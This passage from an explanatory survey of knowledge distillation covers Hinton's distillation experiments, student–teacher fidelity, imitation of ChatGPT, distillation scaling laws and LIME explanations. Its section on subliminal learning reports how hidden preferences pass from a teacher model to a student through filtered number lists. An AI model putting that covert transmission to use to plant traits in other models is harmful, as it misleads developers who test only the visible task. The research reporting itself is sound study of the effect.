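Kim and colleagues trained a small student network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It reached 72.7 per cent accuracy when trained on the true labels, 72.9 on soft targets at *T* = 1, 74.9 at *T* = 5 and 75.5 when trained to match the teacher's logits directly. Direct matching was best or joint best for all five students they tested. But soft targets at a low temperature worked better when the training data contained wrong labels.

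They also showed that as the temperature approaches zero, the gradient depends only on which class each model ranks first. The student then learns from the teacher's class labels, the only teacher output that TREPAN used.

### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits that Papamakarios also used. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and shifted the images by up to two pixels to vary the training data. They trained the student, which had two hidden layers of 800 units, on only the original images.

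| Network | Errors on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 67 |
| Small network, true labels only | 146 |
| Small network, also trained on soft targets at *T* = 20 | 74 |

Soft targets closed 91 per cent of the gap between the small network and the teacher. The small network evidently picked up some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images, although it was not trained on any.

They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The resulting student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87 per cent of the examples of a digit it had never seen in training. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for the class 3 was much too low, as 3 had never been the right answer. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so the student now recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes. Errors on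 the other digits rose from 73 to 95. Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 by its effect on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic.

In a more extreme version of the experiment, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3 per cent of the test images, but a similar correction to the biases for 7 and 8 reduced this to 13.2 per cent.

This was possible because the teacher had been trained on every digit. Its soft targets for an image of an 8 or a 5 include a probability for 3, which is higher for some images than for others, so the student can learn which shapes make an image more like a 3. From class labels alone, the student could have learned only that none of its training images was a 3.

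Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, ran a control that supports this explanation. They used random inputs with random labels, so that a teacher could only memorise its training data. A student trained without any inputs of one class could still recognise that class to some extent. The student's performance dropped sharply when they kept those inputs but set that class's entry to zero in the soft targets for inputs of every other class.

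### Speech recognition

The larger test used a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Google's Android voice search. The model had eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters, and assigned each short frame of audio to one of 14,000 classes. Training used about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million frames. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights, averaged their predictions, and distilled the ensemble into a single network of the same size as one copy.

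| System | Frames classified correctly (%) | Words wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, true labels | 58.9 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1 | 10.7 |
| Distilled single network | 60.8 | 10.7 |

The student kept 86 per cent of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy with a tenth of the computation. The ensemble improved word recognition only slightly, and the student kept all of that improvement to the precision reported. Hinton and colleagues mention another group that distilled a speech model at *T* = 1 and closed only 28 per cent of the gap between a small model and a large one. That group used different data and a student smaller than its teacher, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of temperature.

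A further experiment used only 3 per cent of the training data, about 20 million frames. A network trained on the true labels for these frames peaked at 44.5 per cent accuracy and then got worse as it overfitted. When trained on soft targets from a teacher model that had been trained on all the data, the same network settled at 57.0 per cent, only about two points below the teacher, with no need to stop training early. The teacher's probabilities gave the network some information about the other 97 per cent of the data.

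### What a class label leaves out

In the slides for their talk *Dark knowledge*, Hinton and colleagues explain the difference in terms of information. A label that names one of *N* classes carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 1 bit for TREPAN on a two-class problem and less than 14 bits for the speech model. A list of probabilities has no such limit, apart from the precision of the numbers.

The referral network used earlier to illustrate TREPAN shows how much this can matter. It has weights of 4 for fever, 2 for cough and 2 for rash, and a bias of −5. If its output unit converts the sum into a probability with the standard logistic function, four queries give these answers:

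| Patient | Class | Probability of "refer" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no symptoms | don't refer | 0.007 | −5 |
| fever only | don't refer | 0.269 | −1 |
| cough only | don't refer | 0.047 | −3 |
| rash only | don't refer | 0.047 | −3 |

The four class labels are identical, so a tree built from them would never predict a referral. The probabilities, however, are enough to reconstruct the entire network. Each one converts back to a logit. The first logit is the bias, and subtracting it from the others gives the three weights. TREPAN would need further queries with combinations of symptoms to discover that some patients are referred.

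Networks with hidden layers are harder to recover, but the same thing can happen on a larger scale. Behrens and Zdeborová trained linear teachers with 1,600 inputs to memorise random labels, and gave each student the teacher's logits for 80 per cent of the examples. Once it had about 1,600 logits, one for each of the teacher's weights, the student recovered the teacher almost exactly and classified at least 99 per cent of the remaining examples correctly, although their labels were random. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random classes. A second GPT-2, trained on the teacher's soft targets for 80 per cent of the sequences, classified 65 per cent of the others correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

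Outputs with no assigned meaning can still carry information about the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a result by Cloud and colleagues in which an MNIST teacher had three extra logits that didn't correspond to any digit. A student trained only on those three logits recognised more than half of the test digits. The paper found that changes to the biases alone could not account for this, and left the explanation open.

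TREPAN lost this information because it was designed to work with any classifier, and Craven could partly make up for the loss by querying the network more. A readable student model also can't use all the detail in a soft target, because a tree with a few leaves can produce only a few different outputs.

### Accuracy without agreement

Both papers describe the student's task as imitation. Ba and Caruana noted that a perfect mimic would make the same mistakes as its teacher, and Hinton and colleagues wanted a small model that generalises in the same way as the large one. But both teams judged the student by its accuracy, and neither paper reports how often the student and its teacher gave the same answer.

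As with Craven's C4.5 trees, the accuracy figures only set limits on fidelity, depending on how far the two models' mistakes overlap. In per cent, the limits are:

| Experiment | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana | 89.0 | 85.8 | 74.8 | 96.8 |
| MNIST, Hinton and colleagues | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
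| Speech frames, Hinton and colleagues | 61.1 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 99.7 |

The lowest values are implausible for students trained on their teachers' outputs, but nothing in the papers narrows the range. Fidelity on MNIST has to be high because both networks are nearly always right, but the student could still have repeated anywhere from none to all of the teacher's 67 mistakes.

This hardly mattered for Hinton and colleagues' purpose. They wanted a speech recogniser that needed less computation, and a student that corrected some of the ensemble's mistakes would only have been better. They even encouraged such corrections by also training the student on the true labels. They explain that a small model usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and that it helps if it errs towards the correct answer. In their argument about depth, by contrast, Ba and Caruana were trying to learn about the teacher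 from its student, so they needed agreement figures like those Craven had reported in 1996.

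## Whether distilled students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) reported how often students agreed with their teachers, which the early papers on distillation had left out. Distillation often made the students more accurate, but on most problems a student disagreed with its teacher on roughly one test case in ten or more, even when an exact copy was possible.

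### Two measures and a baseline

Their first measure is *top-1 agreement*, the share of test inputs for which both models rank the same class first. This is the fidelity *F* that Craven reported for his trees. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the full lists of probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where *p* is the teacher's list and *q* is the student's. It is zero only if the lists are identical.

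Top-class agreement and divergence can rank students differently. Suppose a teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 agrees with the teacher on the top class but has a divergence of 0.22. A student that gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 disagrees on the top class but has a divergence of only 0.09.

Agreement figures also need the baseline that Craven's lacked. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a second student from a separately trained teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. Only the difference between the two students' agreement with the first teacher reflects imitation of that particular teacher, and this difference was often small.

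### Students that could have been exact copies

In *self-distillation* the student has the same architecture as its teacher, so the teacher's own weights are one perfect solution. Stanton and colleagues trained these students on the teacher's outputs instead of true labels.

In an easy case, distillation worked as expected. The teacher was a small digit-recognition network trained on only 200 MNIST images, so that it was about 85 per cent accurate and made plenty of mistakes for the student to copy. The student learned from the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 images from a larger collection. With enough images, the student and teacher agreed on more than 99 per cent of predictions, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes.

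The harder case used CIFAR-100 and a 56-layer ResNet. Agreement between student and teacher rose as Stanton and colleagues added GAN-generated images to the transfer set, but it stayed below 80 per cent. The student's accuracy started above the teacher's and fell towards it as agreement improved.

Lack of capacity can't explain this, since the student was as large as the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. The problem also appeared with a different kind of network, with the much larger ImageNet photo collection (agreement of 86 to 88 per cent), and with text.

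### How a student gains by failing to match

Like Zhou's extracted rules, a student can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it. In the text experiment, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Because there are only two classes, the formulas used earlier for Craven's heart patients can separate the disagreements into reviews that only the teacher classified correctly and reviews that only the student did. All figures are percentages of test reviews.

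| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Spoiled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one network | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| ensemble of three | 81.8 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| ensemble of five | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The student of a single network disagreed with its teacher on 13.5 per cent of the reviews. It corrected slightly more mistakes than it introduced, so it scored a point higher. This is probably because some of a network's mistakes are accidents of one training run, and a student that learns the general pattern but not every quirk will avoid some of them. An ensemble has already averaged many of these accidents away, so a student that disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong.

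*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) goes further and argues that some systematic departures from the teacher are desirable. But how matching the teacher affects a student's performance depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in self-distillation on small data sets, students with higher fidelity gained more, although none fully agreed with their teachers. When a student has too little data to do well alone, following the teacher more closely probably removes more mistakes than it adds.

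But if the student is meant to describe its teacher, the 7.3 per cent of reviews it corrected also count as errors. Stanton and colleagues added a practical reason to care about fidelity, since people may want the student to inherit the teacher's other good properties, such as well-calibrated probabilities. Among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

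### More data and different data

Stanton and colleagues tested whether students differed from their teachers because they had seen too few of the teacher's answers, or the wrong ones. They used an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and tried a wide range of transfer data. With flipped and shifted training images, at a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher 84.5 per cent of the time. The best alternative, which blended pairs of images, raised agreement to 86 per cent. Random noise and photographs of house numbers lowered both agreement and accuracy. No choice of data brought the student close to its teacher, whereas removing unrealistic queries had made Craven's telephone trees much more faithful.

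In another experiment, the teacher was trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training set. A student distilled on that same half was more accurate than one distilled on the other half, but agreed with the teacher less often. This is probably because a teacher classifies almost all of its own training images correctly, so its outputs on them resemble the true labels and reveal little about its mistakes. Reusing the teacher's training set, as Hinton and colleagues recommended, may therefore produce a student that is more accurate but matches the teacher less closely. Distilling on both halves worked best, but the student still agreed with the teacher only about 85 per cent of the time.

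### The student fails on its own training data

Stanton and colleagues then checked whether the students matched their teachers on the transfer set itself, and found that they often didn't. In self-distillation with 50,000 GAN images, agreement was 95 per cent. It fell to 60 per cent when they combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, yet that combination gave better agreement on test images than several milder ones. Varied data give the student more information about the teacher but also make the teacher harder to match.

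Training was therefore failing to find a solution that existed. Stanton and colleagues studied this in a smaller network, ResNet-20, after removing a component that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79 per cent of the training images. After 5,000 passes, many times more than usual, it agreed on only 83 per cent, and another common optimiser did worse.

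They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5 per cent, the student suddenly reached nearly complete agreement with the teacher. Training lowers the error step by step, so a student that starts far from the teacher's weights ends up at a different solution from the one that copies the teacher exactly.

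TREPAN's greedy search could also miss an exact solution, but Craven blamed the low fidelity of his promoter trees on the limits of decision trees. The 2021 result is new because it rules out the explanation that the student is a kind of model that cannot match its teacher.

### Imitating ChatGPT

With language models, researchers returned to the most basic setting of the 1990s, in which the target returns only answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups collected its replies and trained smaller open models on them. Some claimed that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of imitation data.

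In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70 per cent of the students' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The students did less well against ChatGPT on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving. The table shows their scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
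| none | 17 | 20 |
| broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| about 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models worse at factual questions, but training the larger model on a small set of relevant queries closed almost two-thirds of its gap with the target. Like Craven's trees, the student learned the target's behaviour in the region the queries covered.

The students had mainly copied ChatGPT's style. Because ChatGPT's replies vary, Gudibande and colleagues used a second ChatGPT reply to the same question as a baseline for measuring this. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13 per cent of the time, the best student 81 per cent and ChatGPT, on a second try, 83 per cent. The overall impression of similarity hid disagreements about facts, much as average fidelity hid disagreements with Craven's trees. The students also learned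 to decline objectionable requests, as ChatGPT does.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that broad imitation would need a better starting model or vastly more data. Later developers supplied much more data, and they often owned the teacher, so they could use its probabilities as well as its text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that improved when developers used distillation from the start of training, though they also cite one report of the opposite. Their experiments used up to 512 billion tokens, over 3,000 times as many as the ChatGPT imitations used. These successes are consistent with the 2023 conclusion.

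### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token of real text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which improving the teacher made the student worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*.

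Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula that accounts for it. In outline,

$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where *L_S* and *L_T* are the losses of student and teacher, *N_S* is the student's size and *D_S* is the number of tokens it trains on. *L̃_S* is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are constants. The second term measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, but *g* grows as the teacher improves. Once the second term rises faster than the first one falls, a stronger teacher does harm.

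The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small, thoroughly trained teacher can be as unsuitable as a large one. The KL divergence between teacher and student also grew steadily as teachers improved, so students imitated better teachers less closely. Stanton and colleagues had found the opposite when they strengthened an ensemble teacher by adding members. Agreement between student and teacher kept rising up to twelve members, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities. Whether a more accurate teacher is harder to copy therefore depends on how it became more accurate.

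With enough text and computation, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, though this took longer for larger students. If a developer must also train the teacher, and needs it for only one student, the whole budget is better spent training the student directly.

Busbridge and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the student's performance, and its agreement with the teacher was secondary. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared teachers' and students' written answers on reasoning tasks. Distillation raised agreement more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but a student's agreement with its teacher did not correlate significantly with its performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained test score shouldn't count by default as evidence of successful distillation, and notes that the field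 still has no general standard for reporting what a student has lost.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The students described so far resembled their teachers less than their makers assumed. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported the reverse, which they called *subliminal learning*. In one example, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls far more often when asked for its favourite animal. A control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, did not. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning that any model could learn.

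A theoretical result explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + δ. If δ is small, the teacher's output on some input changes by about *J*δ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student now takes one training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by

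$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's step, and it points partly towards the teacher's step whenever the teacher's output has changed. This holds for any input, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned. The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights, because their derivatives then differ.

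The MNIST student described earlier, which learned to recognise digits from three meaningless outputs, is an extreme case. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), its training inputs were also synthetic, such as random noise. Its training data included no images of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's scores for digits.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that its guarantee applies only to the first step, near the shared starting point, and that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a step towards the teacher's weights will transfer a particular preference.

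Stanton and colleagues tested a shared starting point in 2021 and found that it made almost no difference. Students that began with the teacher's initial weights agreed with it on 77.1 per cent of test images, compared with 77.2 per cent for the others. Both groups learned from the teacher's outputs on the same task they were tested on, so there was little need for indirect transfer. A shared start probably matters most when the transfer data contain no direct information about the behaviour in question.

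### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the animal experiment and extended it to people and chess moves. In one of the strongest results, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of replies, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a model trained on ordinary numbers. But students chose some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text for only two of five animals.

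Abilities can also pass to the student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on the same model counted letters better after training on the teacher's answers to general instructions, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. The control stayed at 26.6 per cent, and a student built on a different model did not improve.

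There is less agreement about what makes the transfer possible. Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate complexity and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. One student named wolves in about 50 per cent of replies with those instructions and 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces most of the effect to a single direction. The teacher's instruction adds this direction to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns to add it to its own. When adding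 the direction for an animal didn't change the original model's preferences, the preference for that animal didn't transfer.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict the stronger versions of these claims. They found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and also between models that began with different weights. For Pythia, a family of small models, they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much those students' preference had risen.

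| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| initial weights, but not order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| order of training data, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Sharing the initial weights helps transfer but isn't necessary. Part of the effect may come simply from how often each number occurs in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in the Pythia family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family. These were small models trained under many different settings, so the results show that transfer between different models can happen, but not that it is common.

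Craven worried that a surrogate would copy too little. With subliminal learning, a student may also copy behaviour that nobody queried or wanted it to learn. This had no real counterpart in the 1990s, when a decision tree shared no weights with the network it described. Measuring how well a student continues lists of numbers would not reveal that it had picked up its teacher's preference for owls. The side effects can also go beyond the trait. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, Qwen refused 20 to 25 per cent of questions about its favourite politician before the trait training, and fewer afterwards. To find such changes, a tester has to ask the student about subjects absent from its training data and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on the same task by an ordinary teacher.

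## LIME: a separate surrogate for each prediction

A distilled student is usually as hard to read as its teacher, so it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why a model predicted flu for one patient. TREPAN's tree gives a reason, but it may be the wrong one for that patient. A tree with 94 per cent fidelity can still disagree with the network on nearly every case close to a particular input, because those cases may all lie in the other 6 per cent.

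LIME, short for *local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*, builds a new local surrogate for each prediction. Each local surrogate can be much simpler than a surrogate for the whole model. "Model-agnostic" means that, like TREPAN, LIME can use any classifier as its target.

### Explaining one prediction

Gallant's MACIE had justified single conclusions in the 1980s, and Craven had suggested describing a network in one context by holding some features fixed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a prediction by its gradient, the rate at which the predicted probability changes as each feature increases. In their model of which chemicals cause mutations, adding an epoxide (a reactive ring of atoms) generally raised the probability, but not in steroids. Chemists already knew of this exception, but a description of the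 whole model could easily miss it. When the target model returned only classes, not probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues first trained a global surrogate on its outputs and took the surrogate's gradient. One surrogate, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, classified 2 per cent of the test digits differently from its target.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed that changing one feature at a time can mislead. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both values look irrelevant. They used *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The rule averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. With both values hidden, the chance of a 1 is three-quarters. Revealing both adds the remaining quarter, and each value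 gets half of that increase. Their method needs only the target's inputs and outputs, but in the worst case it takes about 65,000 samples per feature to bring 99 per cent of the estimates within 0.01 of the true values.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input in terms people can understand. These *interpretable features* need not be the ones the target uses. For a text, each feature indicates whether a particular word is present, even if the target converts words into long lists of numbers. For an image, each feature indicates whether a patch of similar pixels, called a *superpixel*, is visible. Together, the features give an input *x* a second description, *x′*, made up of ones and zeros.

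LIME next makes thousands of altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly picks how many features to keep and which ones. It deletes the other words or greys out the other superpixels, then queries the target with the result, *z*. The target returns *f*(*z*), the probability of the class that LIME is explaining.

Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each has the weight

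$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *G* is the family of surrogates it may choose from, *L* measures how badly *g* matches the target near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. *G* could contain decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, which multiply each interpretable feature by a coefficient and add up the results. Their measure of mismatch is the weighted squared error

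$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

with *z′* the list of ones and zeros for the copy *z*.

LIME sets Ω to zero for models that use at most *K* features and to infinity for all others. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so it selects them with the *lasso*, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares.

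With 5,000 copies, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier.

### Three words by hand

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad film" a probability of 0.9 of being positive. LIME explains this prediction with *K* = 2 and σ = 0.25, and happens to draw each of the seven versions that keep at least one word exactly once. The cosine distance from the original review is 0.18 for versions with two words and 0.42 for versions with one.

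| Version | Target's probability | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| not bad | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| not film | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| bad film | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

The lasso selects "not" and "bad", and the weighted fit gives

$$g = -0.24 + 0.71 \times \text{not} + 0.41 \times \text{bad}$$

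where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. (The paper's formula for *g* has no constant term, but the fit would be poor without one.) "Bad" has a positive coefficient because deleting it from this review lowers the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.4. That is correct here and would be wrong for most reviews that contain the word.

The surrogate is within 0.07 of the target whenever at least one of the two selected words remains. On "film" alone it returns −0.24, which can't be a probability, but that version has little weight. The coefficients also depend on σ. If σ were large enough to weight all seven versions equally, the coefficient of "bad" would fall to 0.14. Researchers later tested LIME for this sensitivity.

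### LIME beside TREPAN

Both methods treat the target as an oracle and fit a readable model to its answers. They make different choices at almost every later step:

| Step | TREPAN | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Target's answer | a class | usually a probability |
| Inputs queried | training cases, plus synthetic cases based on their frequencies | altered copies of one input |
| Weight of each case | equal within a node | higher near the input |
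| Surrogate | one tree for all inputs | one linear model per prediction |
| Limit on size | number of internal nodes | number of features, *K* |

LIME queries the model with altered copies of an input, such as a review with half its words missing or a photograph with grey patches, and these don't follow the distribution of real inputs. Unrealistic queries also harmed Craven's telephone trees. LIME gives distant copies less weight, but this only partly removes the risk, since even a close copy can be unlike any real input.

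TREPAN also selects where to draw more cases as the tree grows, and it can use different features in each branch. LIME draws all its copies of the input without regard to the target's outputs. If the target is highly nonlinear even near the input, a linear surrogate will fit badly no matter how many copies LIME draws.

LIME controls the size of an explanation more directly than Craven's trees did. One of those trees had only two internal nodes but 41 conditions, whereas a LIME explanation with *K* = 10 lists at most ten features. LIME also made an advance by separating the interpretable features in its explanations from the features the target model uses, because a tree that tested the coordinates of a word embedding (a list of numbers standing for a word) would be useless to a reader.

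LIME explains only one prediction at a time and has to query the target again for each. To give a wider view, Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, which picks a small set of predictions and shows their explanations. It scores each feature by the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all the explanations. It then repeatedly adds the explanation whose features not yet covered have the highest total score. This greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage of important features. Unlike a surrogate tree, the resulting set doesn't give an answer for every input.

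### What the paper calls faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the explanations were faithful by applying LIME to models that people can interpret directly. They trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to classify reviews of books and of DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each data set. They limited both models to at most ten features per review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. They then measured *recall*, the share of those words that appeared in a ten-word explanation.

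LIME's recall was above 90 per cent for both models on both data sets. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word at each step until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. The method of Baehrens and colleagues had low recall overall.

Unlike Craven's fidelity, recall doesn't compare the surrogate's answers with the target's. In the three-word example, a surrogate with coefficients of −0.71 and −0.41 would name the right two words and score 100 per cent recall, but get the direction of both effects wrong. Recall also doesn't show how well LIME works on complicated targets, because nobody knows the right list of words for them.

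The paper also uses "faithful" to mean that *L* is low. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can estimate this kind of faithfulness from the altered copies and show it to the user, which would warn of a bad fit. But they report no such estimates, and estimates from the copies used for fitting would tend to be optimistic. For an equivalent of Craven's measure, one would draw new copies from a stated distribution around the input and count how often the surrogate and the target agree on them.

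### Simulated users

The next experiment came closer to such a test, because the surrogate had to predict the target's answer to a new query. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy. The target's prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed all those features from the review. A simulated user had to judge this from the explanation, by removing the untrustworthy features listed there and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed.

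The targets were logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a random forest of 1,000 trees. The score was F1, which is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. Over 100 runs, the averages for the eight combinations of target and data set fell in these ranges, in per cent:

| Explanation | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
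| LIME | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Gradient of a global surrogate | 81.7 | 94.3 |
| Greedy removal | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Random features | 14.2 | 14.8 |

LIME was best in every combination, though on the random forests the gradient method was only about two points behind. The two weakest methods were at a disadvantage because they assign no coefficients, so their simulated users rejected a prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature. With ten features chosen at random, and a quarter of features untrustworthy on average, that would happen about 94 per cent of the time.

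Another simulation tested whether explanations help users choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until the validation accuracies were within 0.1 per cent of each other and the test accuracies differed by at least 5 per cent. A simulated user identified artificial features in a few explanations, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on them. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy removal. When the user saw only a few examples, selecting them with SP-LIME worked much better than selecting them at random.

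### People choosing and repairing classifiers

The task in the human studies was to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an archive of internet newsgroups. A support vector machine classified 94.0 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

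Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. It scored only 88.6 per cent on the archive, but on a new collection of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects it scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each person saw six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and 100 people took part in each version of the test.

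People were good at picking the classifier that did better on the new pages, whichever kind of explanation they saw. They did best with LIME explanations chosen by SP-LIME. Greedy explanations also worked well, so part of the benefit came simply from seeing which words mattered.

In a follow-up, workers read ten explanations from the worse classifier and marked words for removal. Ten workers did the first round, five more worked on each of the resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the new web pages rose, although each round took a worker only 3.6 minutes on average and none of the workers knew that the web pages existed. This is strong evidence that the explanations were useful, but they could be useful without predicting the classifier's behaviour precisely, because a worker deleting "Posting" needs to know only that the word matters to the classifier.

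### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise.

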